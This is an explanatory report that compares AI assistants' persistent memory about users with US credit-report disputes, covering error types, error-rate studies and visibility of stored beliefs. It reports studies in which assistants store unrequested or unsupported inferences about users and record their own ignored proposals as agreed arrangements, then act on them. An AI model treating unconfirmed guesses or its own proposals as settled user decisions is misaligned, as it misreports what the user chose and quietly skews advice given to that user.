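# Correcting what an AI assistant believes about its user, with lessons from credit-report disputes

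## What assistants store about their users, and how a credit report is disputed

An AI assistant with persistent memory keeps information about its user from one conversation to the next and uses it when answering. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all have such a feature. They store facts the user dictated as well as conclusions the user never stated, and some of this information is wrong. This report uses "belief" to mean any stored statement or conclusion about a user that an assistant relies on when it answers, without implying that the assistant is conscious.

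People had to correct organisations' records about them long before AI assistants existed. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave Americans a legal right to dispute errors in their credit files, which specialised companies use to compile and sell reports on how people have handled debt. More than fifty years of disputes have produced a good deal of evidence about how such a procedure works and where it fails. A credit report, though, goes to lenders, employers and landlords who are making a decision about the person, whereas an assistant mostly uses its beliefs to answer the person they concern.

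### Where an assistant keeps its beliefs

The simplest record an assistant keeps about its user is a saved memory, a single short statement stored separately from the chats. OpenAI added saved memories to ChatGPT in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of how the feature developed, ChatGPT wrote these entries only during a conversation, and they tended to go out of date. For example, a note about a trip next month stayed unchanged after the trip.

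In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that builds a description of the user from many past conversations. A much stronger version followed in June 2026. The user sees the result as a memory summary, which the system keeps rewriting from chats and other sources. After a trip, for instance, the process should change a line saying the user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went. A summary therefore keeps up with events better than a list does, but it is harder to dispute because the wording a user objects to may change within days.

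An assistant can also consult original sources, such as past chats. Claude searches a user's past chats by retrieval-augmented generation, which finds passages relevant to the request and adds them to what the model reads before it answers. Anthropic's help page, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, explains that these searches appear in the conversation as visible steps. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists ChatGPT's possible sources, which include past chats, saved memories, files in the user's library, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, the standing directions a user writes. Gemini can draw on Gmail, Photos and Search history once the user grants access. Google's *Make the switch* also invites new users to paste in a summary of their preferences generated by a rival assistant, so Gemini's beliefs about a user can come from conversations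 it has never processed.

Many of an assistant's beliefs about its user only restate what the user said. Others are inferences the user never stated. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from ChatGPT. One participant typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved the memory "User likes Nirvana." The guess is probably right, but people also ask this when making a playlist for somebody else. Another memory recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions.

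In that collection, 52% of the memories held psychological information, most often a desire or a goal. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified the memories, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels against their own. Users state many of their desires outright, so a recorded desire is not necessarily an inference. Still, storing so much information about motives and feelings leaves a lot of room for guesswork.

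### One message, from writing to answer

Dana is an invented user whose assistant keeps both saved memories and a summary, as ChatGPT did from April 2025. She asks it to help with a hardship letter, which asks a lender to lower or postpone payments because the borrower has run into trouble. The letter is for her brother, who has lost his job and cannot keep up with his loan payments. Dana's own finances are sound, and she has said nothing about them.

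The model writes the memory while it handles Dana's request. When Dash and colleagues studied ChatGPT, the model could call several tools, including one named "bio" that stored, updated and deleted memories. The model sent the tool a short text, the tool returned a confirmation, and the text joined the user's list. In conversations that produced at least one memory, about one prompt in eleven triggered this sequence. Dana's prompt also triggers it, and the stored text is "Dana is in financial difficulty", which leaves out the brother.

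From then on, the sentence is separate from the conversation. Connecting the two again depends on provenance, the record of which message or file a belief came from, who asserted it, and when. ChatGPT's data exports linked each tool message to the message that had called it, and Dash and colleagues used those links to find the prompt behind each memory. For Dana, the same link would lead to the hardship letter and expose the mistake, which can't be seen from the stored sentence alone.

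Some weeks later the background process revises Dana's summary and adds a line describing her as anxious about money. This conclusion about her state of mind rests on a mistaken one about her circumstances. Dash and colleagues suggest that earlier entries may influence later ones in real memories too. They measured how many of a memory's words appeared in the user's record, and the match improved sharply once they counted earlier memories as part of that record. This is thin evidence, because any longer text will contain more of those words.

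In the spring Dana asks how large a mortgage she should take on to buy a flat. OpenAI says that ChatGPT searches a user's history for relevant context only when this is likely to improve the answer. Claude's older memory, which Anthropic still offers on its Enterprise plans, supplies a summary to every new conversation outside a project and rewrites it every 24 hours. With either system, the text the model reads before answering Dana could easily include her supposed money trouble. The reply recommends a smaller loan than her income would support and suggests that she wait a year and build up savings first.

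OpenAI's demonstrations show how much stored context can change an answer. When asked about flash equipment for underwater photography, ChatGPT gave a general checklist without memory, but with memory it named the one trigger that suited the user's camera housing and preferred flash. OpenAI also shows a failure, in which the assistant relied on a stale memory and listed all-night places in Singapore for a user who had already gone home to California and wanted takeaway food that was still open. That user can easily see the mistake, but Dana has no reason to look for a cause behind cautious mortgage advice, because it reads like ordinary prudence.

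### Who starts the writing

Dana never told the assistant to remember anything, and evidence from ChatGPT suggests this is normal. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined chat histories donated in February 2026 by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The histories contained 7,051 memory updates from 766 people. For each update, the researchers searched the user message just before it for a command to remember, store or forget something. Their word lists reflected the main languages of the sample, including Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and the matching allowed for misspellings. They found a command in 4.64% of cases and classed the other 95.36% as automatic.

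Dash and colleagues had reached almost the same figure with participants who lived mainly in Europe and the United States, finding that 84 of their 2,050 memories, or 4%, followed an explicit request. The agreement across such different populations is impressive, though it is partly due to a shared method. Both teams looked for telltale words, so they would miss an unusually phrased request and could mistake another use of "remember" for a command. But the share of automatic entries is too large for such errors to explain. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later description of saved memories as dependent on "strong cues", which the company illustrates with an instruction to remember. Even so, plenty of people may be glad that they don't have to dictate their preferences.

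The 95% figure describes an older system that stored memories as a list. Zaman and Hoque note that by September 2026 OpenAI had made a memory summary the default, though users could switch back to the list. The data export no longer appeared to contain memory entries, which would make the same count hard to repeat. Because the summary is written in the background, users control even less of what it stores. OpenAI describes the summary as a way to take in context that comes up naturally, without explicit requests.

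Claude has moved in the same direction. Zaman and Hoque's description of its memory as based mainly on material that users manage themselves is out of date. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that Claude now adds topics to memory during a chat without the user having to say "remember this". Each topic is a short file that the user can read, edit or delete. Claude leaves out sensitive subjects such as health, religious belief and politics unless the user opts in. Anthropic's examples do not include money trouble, but the list is open-ended, so it is unclear whether the default setting would have kept Dana's sentence out.

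Google's arrangement is similar. When a user has Memory switched on, Gemini refers to past chats and generates what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "personalised insights", and it may use sensitive information from those chats. Gemini separately stores instructions that the user asks it to save. Zaman and Hoque could not produce a comparable percentage for Claude or Gemini because they found no memory field in the data they exported from either assistant. However, Anthropic states that its exports include all memory data, so outside researchers may still be able to produce one for Claude.

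All three companies offer memory that can add information about users without their instructions. When users ask an assistant to remember a fact, they know it is on record and have some chance of noticing a mistake, but they usually learn about a conclusion the assistant drew on its own only later, if at all.

### Credit files and the right to dispute them

Consumers do not write their credit files either. A credit bureau is a company that compiles these files and sells reports drawn from them. Lenders, debt collectors and other firms, called furnishers, supply the bureau with the information. For example, a bank that issues a credit card regularly tells the bureau how much the customer owes and whether the last payment was on time.

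The bureau adds this to the customer's file, which legally means all the information on that person that the bureau records and retains, however it is stored. When the customer applies for a mortgage, the lender buys a report based on the file. The report lists accounts, debts and missed payments, and often comes with a score that condenses them into a single number. The file is roughly like an assistant's memory, and the report is like an answer the assistant produces from that memory on a given occasion. If a payment is wrongly marked as late, the lender can refuse the loan because of it, and the lender may know the customer only through the report.

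A dispute is a person's formal objection that an item about them is wrong or incomplete. The 1970 Act told bureaus to look into disputes "within a reasonable period of time". Congress rewrote the procedure in 1996 and replaced that phrase with fixed deadlines. In its present form, the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* obliges a bureau to handle a dispute free of charge and in this order:

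1. Within five business days of receiving the dispute, the bureau notifies the furnisher and passes on all the relevant information that the consumer has sent.
2. Within 30 days of receiving the dispute, the bureau completes a reinvestigation, the check that it must make when a consumer disputes an item. The check must be reasonable, and the bureau must consider any relevant material from the consumer. If such material arrives during the 30 days, the bureau may take up to 15 days more, unless it has already found the item wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify.
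3. If the item turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete, or if the bureau cannot verify it, the bureau deletes or modifies the item and informs the furnisher.
4. Within five business days of finishing, the bureau sends the consumer written results and a new report based on the revised file. The consumer may then ask how the bureau checked the item and which furnishers it contacted.
5. If the reinvestigation does not settle the matter, the consumer may add a brief statement to the file. The bureau may limit it to 100 words if it helps the consumer to write it. Any later report that contains the item must note the dispute and carry the statement or a fair summary.

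A cardholder whose dispute reaches the bureau on 1 June should therefore have a decision by the end of the month, or by the middle of July if she sends in a bank statement during the investigation. The bureau treats an item that nobody can verify the same way as one that is plainly false, which greatly affects who has to prove what.

The law lets the bureau shorten the procedure in two ways. It may drop a dispute that it reasonably judges frivolous or irrelevant, including one with too little information to investigate, but it must give the consumer its reasons within five business days and say what is missing. It may also delete the disputed item within three business days. This is the least work for the bureau because it then need not notify the furnisher or send the full written results, though it must still confirm the deletion and supply a corrected report.

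Correcting a credit file does not automatically notify those who bought the old report. After a deletion, the consumer can ask the bureau to notify anyone she names who received the item within the past six months, or within two years if the report was for an employer. The CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* advises consumers that fixing an error generally means contacting both the bureau and the furnisher, the company that supplied the information.

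### The Equifax order

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a federal agency that supervises the credit bureaus and enforces the credit reporting law. On 17 January 2025 it issued an order against Equifax, one of the largest credit bureaus, which holds data on most American adults. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) reports that Equifax processes about 765,000 disputes a month. This count includes repeated disputes and does not show how many of the disputed items were wrong.

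The CFPB found that Equifax had violated the Act throughout the dispute process and that the flaws in its systems dated back to at least October 2017. According to the agency's summary page, *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, the order requires Equifax to comply with the law and pay a $15 million civil penalty. That is less than two dollars for each dispute the company handles in a year.

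Equifax consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings, except for the facts that give the agency jurisdiction. The findings come from a regulator that had reviewed the company's procedures and systems, but they were not tested at trial. They are therefore strong evidence of how Equifax handled disputes, though weaker than an admission or a court's judgment.

The order appears to remain in force. In June 2026 the CFPB's docket for the case listed only the order and Equifax's written consent. The CFPB can end orders early, however. In November 2025 it terminated a 2023 order against TransUnion, another large bureau, and waived any alleged failure to comply with it (CFPB, 2025).

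## What counts as a wrong belief, and how often beliefs are wrong

Dispute counts such as Equifax's also miss the errors that people overlook. To estimate an error rate, researchers must decide what counts as an error and who judges whether an item contains one. Studies of credit reports differ so much on both that their results range from 0.24% to 79%. Results for AI assistants vary at least as widely, partly because a belief can be wrong in several different ways.

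### Six ways a belief can be wrong

The faults below can overlap. The examples concern Dana, the invented user whose assistant confused her finances with her brother's.

- False: the belief was never true. The assistant has Dana down as a nurse, but she is an accountant.
- About someone else: the belief is true of another person. Dana's supposed financial difficulty is really her brother's.
- Out of date: the belief used to be true. The assistant still thinks Dana has a flatmate, who in fact moved out last year.
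- Incomplete or misleading: the belief is true as far as it goes, but it leaves out something that would change a reader's conclusion. Dana did miss a loan payment, but only because her bank had blocked her account by mistake.
- Promoted in status: the assistant has stored a remark, guess or proposal as an established fact or standing preference. Dana asked what a ten-year fixed mortgage would cost, and the memory says that she wants one.
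- A fixed trait drawn from one episode: the belief describes what the user is generally like, on the evidence of something that happened once. Dana lost a receipt, and the memory calls her disorganised.

These faults need different repairs. The assistant can delete a false belief, but it may need to keep information about someone else and attach it to the right person, since Dana's brother still needs his letter. An outdated belief needs an end date, and an incomplete one needs the missing fact. If the assistant has treated a question as a fact or invented a trait, it can often record only the event itself, such as that Dana asked about ten-year mortgages or that she lost a receipt in March.

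Credit bureaus also mix people up. *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, explains that bureaus match records to people by details such as name, address and Social Security number. Because Social Security numbers are often missing or mistyped, a bureau may accept a match on the other details and put one person's debt in another person's file. An assistant normally knows whose account it is serving, but it has to work out whom each sentence is about. That can be difficult when people ask for help on behalf of relatives, clients or invented characters.

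An AI can also attribute a user's details to somebody else. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed 14 users of AI companions, chatbots that people use for company, romance or role-play. One participant said that the AI had put the participant's academic details into material about another person. Another said that an AI was still bringing up a cold from weeks earlier. The published themes come from only eight of these users, so the interviews show what kinds of fault occur but not how common they are. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) doesn't give a rate either, because it tests repairs on faults that the researchers planted, such as recording one user's preference for hotels with an airport shuttle as another user's.

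Updating a memory can introduce a new error. *MemTrace* (2026) examines mistakes that several memory systems made in test conversations. One of them, Mem0, which adds memory to AI applications, had recorded that a speaker called Dave went to a car show "last weekend". When Dave later mentioned a different show, Mem0 changed the record to "last Friday", overwriting the first visit with the second. In another case, it changed the date of a piece of art from August to October. A system that keeps rewriting a memory summary has many chances to make such mistakes.

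### Hard cases

Role-play makes it hard to tell what a belief is about. One of the people Guo and colleagues interviewed had moved a story forward by about two years, during which a character's grades improved, but the AI went back to treating the character as a poor student. Within the story, that belief was out of date. Stored as a fact about the user, it would have described a fictional character instead. Another participant had to correct a romantic backstory that the AI had made up for a character. An assistant can therefore be wrong about a fiction, and its memory also has to label the fiction as fiction. One memory collected by Dash and colleagues labels a simulation in a similar way, recording that the user had reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House "in their model". Without those three words, the memory would imply that the user had changed the powers of a real Senate.

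A pasted document causes a different problem. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that infers things about people from their exported ChatGPT histories. In the study, 18 regular users rated 215 of these inferences. One participant had pasted in the description of a job they were applying for, and the tool attributed a very specific detail from it to them. The description was of the employer's ideal candidate, but the detail could still have been true of the participant, since people tend to apply for jobs they are qualified for. Provenance would show that the detail came from the employer's text, which is a good reason to doubt the belief but does not prove it false.

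The memory "User likes Nirvana" may be wrong in two ways. ChatGPT recorded a request as a preference, and if the playlist was for a friend, it also attributed the friend's taste to the user. "User asked for bands similar to Nirvana" would have been correct whoever the music was for, and ChatGPT could still have used it to suggest music.

An AI assistant can also treat a single request as a lasting trait. Monteiro and colleagues' tool inferred an ongoing pattern of behaviour from one participant's request, and the participant wanted to be able to reply, "I only asked you one time." Guo and colleagues heard from a user who was sometimes outgoing but whom an AI treated as introverted in every situation. A label like this is harder to dispute than a wrong date because it is partly true and no single fact refutes it. The user still found that explicit corrections could help.

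Sometimes the belief is right but the assistant applies it badly. Another participant in Guo and colleagues' study asked for something iced to cool down, and the AI reminded them not to have anything cold. If the user does normally avoid cold drinks, changing the stored preference would create an error. The assistant needed to give more weight to what the user had just said.

### True beliefs that users do not want held

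People may also object to a belief that is accurate. Monteiro and colleagues' participants rated 15 of the 215 inferences as accurate but uncomfortable. Such inferences included one about legal records connected with a participant's gender identity and others that exposed unpublished research. Participants rated another 23 as accurate but not useful for the system to have. One person used ChatGPT mainly for work and did not think it needed to remember anything about family.

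Monteiro and colleagues separate correction, which withdraws or revises a mistaken inference, from restriction, which limits how an accurate one may be used. The distinction matters because people often mind some uses more than others. On a five-point scale, average comfort was 3.75 when the AI platform used an inference, 2.58 when advertisers did, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to take actions. A user might therefore not mind the assistant keeping a belief as long as nobody else receives it.

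A restriction can also take effect before the assistant stores anything. *What should AI forget?* (2026) describes Fence, a system that lets users choose categories of sensitive information in advance and keeps conversations containing them out of memory. The study compares this with the usual arrangement, in which users inspect and manage memories afterwards. A time limit is another option. One of Guo and colleagues' participants preferred the AI not to remember a passing mood at all, but thought a week was long enough if it had to.

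If an assistant offered only a "this is wrong" button, users who wanted to remove a true belief would have to lie, and their complaints would inflate any count of errors. Credit law leaves people less room to restrict true information about themselves, because lenders have a legitimate reason to know about payments that really were late. Outsiders rarely have a comparable reason to know what an assistant remembers about its user.

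### The FTC's study of credit reports

The FTC set out to improve on very poor estimates of errors in credit reports. The lowest came from a study that the credit industry commissioned in 1992. Among people whom lenders had refused credit, 8% asked for their report, and 3% of those got the refusal reversed, which gives 0.24%. The study counted people who never looked at their report as having no damaging error. At the other extreme, the US Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, reported in 2004 that 79% of the reports in its survey contained mistakes. Such surveys used unrepresentative samples and counted even harmless mistakes.

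Congress ordered the FTC's study in 2003. The three national bureaus supplied a random sample of people with credit histories, and the FTC invited about 28,500 of them, of whom 3.9% took part. The FTC sent proportionally more invitations to people with low credit scores and offered them $75 instead of $25, because they were less likely to respond and their reports tend to have more entries that could be wrong. 1,001 people gave reliable answers and reviewed 2,968 reports, nearly always one from each bureau per person.

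Each participant went through the reports by phone with a study associate, who explained the entries and helped identify possible mistakes. The FTC called an alleged mistake "potentially material" if it concerned information that commonly affects a credit score, such as a late payment or an account the person said was not theirs. A misspelt address did not count. The associates prepared dispute letters for participants to sign and send, waited at least eight weeks, then obtained new reports and looked for changes.

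FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit scores, calculated how much each correction changed the score. Its analysts took a frozen copy of the original report, altered only the items the bureau had changed in response to the dispute, and recalculated the score. Otherwise, they could have mistaken the effect of a new payment or an old debt dropping off the report for the effect of a correction.

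The study produced several figures that could all pass for "the error rate":

| Result | People, out of 1,001 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disputed at least one potentially material error | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one change to a report | 206 | 21% |
| Had a changed credit score as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Got a change on every disputed item | 97 | 9.7% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 52 | 5.2% |

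A risk tier is a range of credit scores that lenders treat alike, in this case when setting interest rates for car loans. Many corrections don't change the score, and most score changes leave the person in the same tier. But a one-point change that moves someone into another tier can matter more than a 25-point change within a tier.

The figures also depend on whether one counts people or reports. Participants disputed 19% of the reports, and 2.2% of the reports moved to a better tier. The rate per person is higher because someone with one faulty report out of three counts as a person with an error, even though their other two reports count as clean. That rate is more useful to somebody wondering whether they are affected, while the rate per report better measures the quality of the bureaus' data.

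There were enough different figures for both sides to claim support. In the FTC's press release, Howard Shelanski, who headed its Bureau of Economics, called the numbers "eye-opening". The Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), the bureaus' trade association, titled its release *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*. The FTC's release opened with the 5% figure, and the CDIA's website later quoted the same sentence with the word "just" added.

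### The industry's rival study

The credit industry already had its own study. In 2011 the Policy and Economic Research Council (PERC), a research organisation in North Carolina, published *U.S. Consumer Credit Reports* by Turner, Walker and Varghese. It covered 2,338 people and 3,876 reports. Fewer than 1% of the reports had a credit score increase of 25 points or more after a dispute, and about 0.5% moved to a better tier.

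The bureaus paid for this research. The FTC's report names the CDIA as the funder, and American Banker's *Credit Report Errors Are Rare, Industry-Funded Study Says* reported that the three largest credit-reporting firms, which the CDIA represents, had commissioned the study. PERC did not conceal the connection. Its response to critics quoted a statement in which FICO acknowledged the bureaus' sponsorship and urged people not to dismiss the findings because of it. The CDIA's website nevertheless calls the study "independent".

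PERC's method was similar to the FTC's, but several of its choices probably lowered its count of errors. Participants read their reports with a written guide instead of a study associate, and the bureaus' consumer relations staff had advised on the guide. PERC accepted that a coach might uncover more errors but worried that coaching would put off people embarrassed about their finances. Most participants also looked at only one report, and many who thought they had found an error did not dispute it.

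According to *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies* (Turner, Varghese and colleagues, 2013), participants reported a possible mistake of any kind in 19.1% of PERC's reports and 23.9% of the FTC's. Disputes raised the score on 3.1% of PERC's reports and 6.6% of the FTC's. If the people who did not dispute had got the same results as those who did, PERC's figure would have been 6.4%, almost the same as the FTC's. With the same adjustment, 1.2% of PERC's reports would have moved to a better tier, still well below the FTC's 2.2%. The two studies used different scoring formulas and tiers, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

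The two results agree fairly closely, so the funding is a poor reason to reject PERC's data. It is a better reason to look carefully at which figure the industry chose to publicise, because half of one per cent of reports sounds far more reassuring than 5% of people. Turner and colleagues warn against comparing rates per report with rates per person, but their abstract gives the FTC's 2.2% as a share of participants. That figure is a share of reports, and the share of participants is 5.2%.

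### Why a correction does not prove an error

Both studies relied on the dispute process to decide which alleged errors were real. If a bureau changed the item, the FTC treated the error as confirmed. Nobody independently established what the person had owed or paid.

This test misses real errors whenever a bureau refuses to correct them. Of the 262 people who disputed an item, 56 got no change and 109 got only some of the changes they wanted. The FTC did not count the 56 as having a confirmed error, though it acknowledged their reports might still be inaccurate. Its 2015 follow-up went back to participants with unresolved disputes. According to Turner and colleagues, some furnishers trust their own records over a consumer's bank records.

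The test also counts some accurate items as errors. A bureau must remove an item it cannot verify, so a genuine debt becomes a "confirmed error" if the debt collector never answers. Turner and colleagues add that some furnishers change any item a consumer disputes, whatever their records show. They do not know whether this is more common than the opposite policy. The FTC's 21% could therefore be too high or too low.

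The FTC also could not say how many reports had errors that made someone look more creditworthy than they were. Participants mostly disputed negative items, and they might not have noticed a missing debt or might have preferred not to mention it.

Counting corrections would be an even less reliable way to measure how often an assistant is wrong. If the assistant deleted every belief its user objected to, it would appear to have been wrong each time, even when the belief was true but unwanted. If it rejected every objection, it would appear to make no mistakes.

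### Memories without support in the conversation

Dash and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each memory with what the user had actually written. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade 2,050 ChatGPT memories on a five-point scale. Given each user's full history, GPT-4o rated 77% of the memories as restatements or paraphrases of the user's words, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported.

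The memories came from 65 people, or about 32 each. At 4%, an average user would have about 1.3 unsupported memories (32 × 0.04). If each memory independently has a 4% chance of being unsupported, the chance that a user with 32 memories has at least one unsupported memory is 1 − 0.96³², or about 73%. Adding the weakly supported memories raises the average to 2.9 and the chance to 95%.

A low error rate per item can thus become a high error rate per person. Turner and colleagues make a similar calculation for credit files. If each of ten furnishers has errors in its records on 1% of people, close to 10% of the combined files will contain an error, even if the bureau adds none of its own.

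If errors cluster, the average of 1.3 still holds, but the 73% does not. Suppose that a user's 32 memories fall into eight groups of four, and that the memories in each group are either all supported or all unsupported. The chance of having any unsupported memory is then 1 − 0.96⁸, or 28%. Fewer users would be affected, but each would have at least four unsupported memories.

Real errors are probably somewhat clustered. The 2,050 memories came from 1,058 conversations, so a single misunderstanding could easily produce more than one wrong memory. Earlier memories may also shape later ones, as Dana's did. Some people may use ChatGPT in ways that cause more errors, such as writing fiction.

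The 4% may be too high, because GPT-4o did not see the files that users had uploaded. Some of the memories it marked as unsupported may have been based on those files. For example, one user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT stored the user's name. The name was not in the typed message, but it may well have been in the file.

Other features of the grading could make the estimate too low. The evidence that GPT-4o read included earlier memories as well as the user's messages, so a mistaken memory could count as evidence for a later one. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 memories and agreed with GPT-4o in 93.7% of cases on average. That is good agreement, but a few misgraded memories can considerably change the size of a category that makes up only 4% of the total.

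The paper also reports a more flattering headline figure, that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. This figure comes from the team's word-matching measure, and a memory can score well on that measure even if it attaches the words to the wrong person, as Dana's does.

### Supported does not mean true

Even perfect grading would show only whether a memory is grounded, meaning that the text of the conversations supports it. Users joke, exaggerate and make mistakes about themselves. Someone might falsely claim to be a doctor to get a more technical answer, and the memory "User is a doctor" would then be fully grounded but false. A poorly grounded memory can also be true, as "User likes Nirvana" probably is. Checking whether a memory is true requires evidence from outside the transcript, and the obvious person to ask is the user.

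The 18 participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate and 7% as neither accurate nor inaccurate. They found 22 (10%) both wrong and uncomfortable. Dash and colleagues also reported 77%, but their figure is the share of memories they found to be stated or paraphrased. Participants in the Monteiro study generally reacted with more interest than distress, and their average comfort was about 4 out of 5, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

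These ratings do not give an error rate for ChatGPT's memory. The researchers' own tool drew the inferences, and ChatGPT may never have stored anything similar. Most participants rated 12 inferences. Participants chose six that stood out to them, and the tool added the ones it scored as most sensitive among the rest, so the selection was not random. People can also misjudge themselves, especially on personality, though they are well placed to know whether they have changed jobs or own a dog.

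In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) distinguished between whether a claim about a person is supported and whether it is true. They wrote or collected profiles of 150 invented people and gave 12 AI models only three facts about each. The models carried out tasks such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's flat. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged every claim about the person against the three facts. Claims that rested on a stereotype or had no basis counted as unsupported, even when they matched the hidden profile.

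Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims were unsupported. This is far above the 4% for ChatGPT's memories, or 9% if weakly supported ones are included, but the models had little to go on, and some tasks, such as describing a stranger's flat from three facts about their job and hobbies, practically required invention. The rate varied from 27% to 59% by task. These claims also appeared in answers, so the unsupported ones do lasting harm to a user's record only if the assistant later stores them as beliefs.

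### Proposals stored as decisions

An assistant can store its own words as though the user had endorsed them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, created 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as turning down all future cold sales pitches without asking. In one version of the conversation the user agrees, and in another the user ignores the offer. When the next sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it only if the user agreed, and otherwise ask.

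The researchers tested two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model. Of the ignored proposals that the agents stored, 86% to 100% appeared in memory as confirmed information or facts about the user. This is a particularly clear case of status promotion, because the user had not made the remark that the agent promoted. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies status promotion that starts from the user's own claims.

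The promoted memories led the agents to carry out more of the ignored proposals. When memory was switched on, the share they carried out rose by 14 percentage points in Hermes and 11 in OpenJarvis with the Qwen model, and by 6 and 4 points with DeepSeek.

The 86–100% range covers only proposals that the user had ignored and the agent had kept in memory, so it does not mean that nearly all of an agent's memories are wrong. The conversations were artificial, and the researchers did not test ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as their users encounter them. But the rate was so high across two agents and two models that these systems seem to have had almost no way of recording that an offer was still open.

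Assistants have plenty of opportunities to make this mistake in real conversations. Chen and colleagues also looked at WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots, and found that users did not take up 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41.3% only implicitly, without saying yes. In a supplementary test, the agents responded in much the same way whether the user accepted a proposal implicitly or did not respond to it. Requiring an explicit yes would prevent many false memories, but it would discard many arrangements that users were happy with.

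## Whether the person can see what is believed

Users can object to a wrong belief, such as a proposal stored as a decision, only if they find out about it. Dana received cautious mortgage advice and had no reason to suspect a mistake behind it. To get the advice corrected, she would need to see the assistant's belief that she is in financial difficulty and its source, the hardship letter for her brother, which shows how the mistake came about. She would also need something to alert her that the belief had affected the advice, or she would never look for it.

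An assistant can supply one of these without the others. A full list of beliefs doesn't show which of them shaped a particular answer, and a link to an old chat is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the assistant concluded from it. US credit law provides all three, at least on paper.

### What credit law makes visible

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, consumers can ask a bureau to show them the information in their file, and each national bureau must do so for free once a year. The bureau must also name the sources of the information, so a borrower who finds a debt she doesn't recognise can see which lender or debt collector reported it.

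The disclosure need not include credit scores or other predictions about the consumer, so it covers furnishers' reports better than the conclusions drawn from them. This omission is less serious for a credit file, because a score is calculated from the reported items and correcting them also corrects the score. But an assistant relies on beliefs it has inferred, so a disclosure without them would omit much of what a user might want to dispute.

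The alert is an adverse-action notice. A lender that turns down an application wholly or partly because of a credit report must give the applicant this notice. In it, the lender must name the bureau that supplied the report and explain that the bureau did not make the decision. The lender must also tell the applicant that she can dispute the report, and that she can get a free copy if she asks within 60 days. Employers, insurers and landlords have similar duties.

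An adverse-action notice gives people a reason to check their report when an error may have harmed them, though it doesn't suggest that the report contains one. But in the credit industry's 1992 study, only 8% of people who were refused credit asked for their report.

Dana's assistant did not refuse her anything, so there was no such moment. Credit law has faced a similar problem with borrowers who get a loan but pay a higher rate because of their credit report. Since 2011, lenders that offer someone materially worse terms for this reason have generally had to tell them so, although they may instead send applicants their credit scores. Lenders can follow this rule because they know what rates they offer other customers. An assistant has no standard answer to the mortgage question to compare with Dana's. It also acts on the belief it holds, so no separate lender has a duty to send her to the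 file.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show

OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory summary as a high-level view that may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. Users can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them.

A separate feature, Sources, may appear below an answer that used personal context. It can show the chat, memory or file that contributed, which the user may be able to open, delete or mark as not relevant. If Sources listed the memory about financial difficulty below the mortgage advice, Dana would have nearly everything she needs. But OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response, so a harmless-looking list would not rule out a hidden belief.

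Anthropic makes a stronger promise about the beliefs themselves, saying that everything Claude remembers is listed under Topics in the settings. When Claude searches past chats, its answer cites them with links, but Anthropic's help page describes no similar link between an answer and the memory topic behind it. Users who have allowed Claude to remember sensitive subjects see a notice each time it saves something about one. The notice lets them catch a mistake before it affects any advice, though users may not get one for money trouble like Dana's.

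A belief can also outlast its source. If a user deletes a conversation, Claude keeps the memories it made from that conversation, and ChatGPT may also keep a saved memory. If Dana had deleted the chat about the hardship letter, perhaps to protect her brother's privacy, she would have destroyed the best evidence that the belief was about him.

Google introduced its equivalent in November 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reports that Gemini now sorts what it remembers into categories such as work and relationships, and that users can edit the details and view a history of changes. Access is officially limited to adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge could open the summary in a browser with a free account abroad. Before this, users mostly had to ask Gemini what it remembered, and Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete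 what Gemini knows about you*, found its answers inconsistent and often incomplete.

Gemini is less dependable at showing where its information came from. Google says that Gemini "will try to" reference or explain the information it used from connected apps, and that users can ask if it doesn't. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out 'Past Chats' personalization to free users* (2026) says they can also ask whether an answer used past chats. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, which uses older names for these features, describes a label that appears when Gemini has used saved information, though Google warns that Gemini may occasionally display it incorrectly.

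Users can look for memory's influence on an answer by asking the same question without it. Gemini has an option called "Try without personalization", which regenerates a personalised response without the personal context. ChatGPT users can ask again in an unpersonalised temporary chat, and Claude users can start a chat with memory off. If Dana got noticeably bolder mortgage advice this way, she would have good reason to inspect the beliefs stored about her. The test is crude because it removes all personal context at once, and a model may answer the same question differently each time anyway. It also helps only people who already suspect that memory is affecting their answers.

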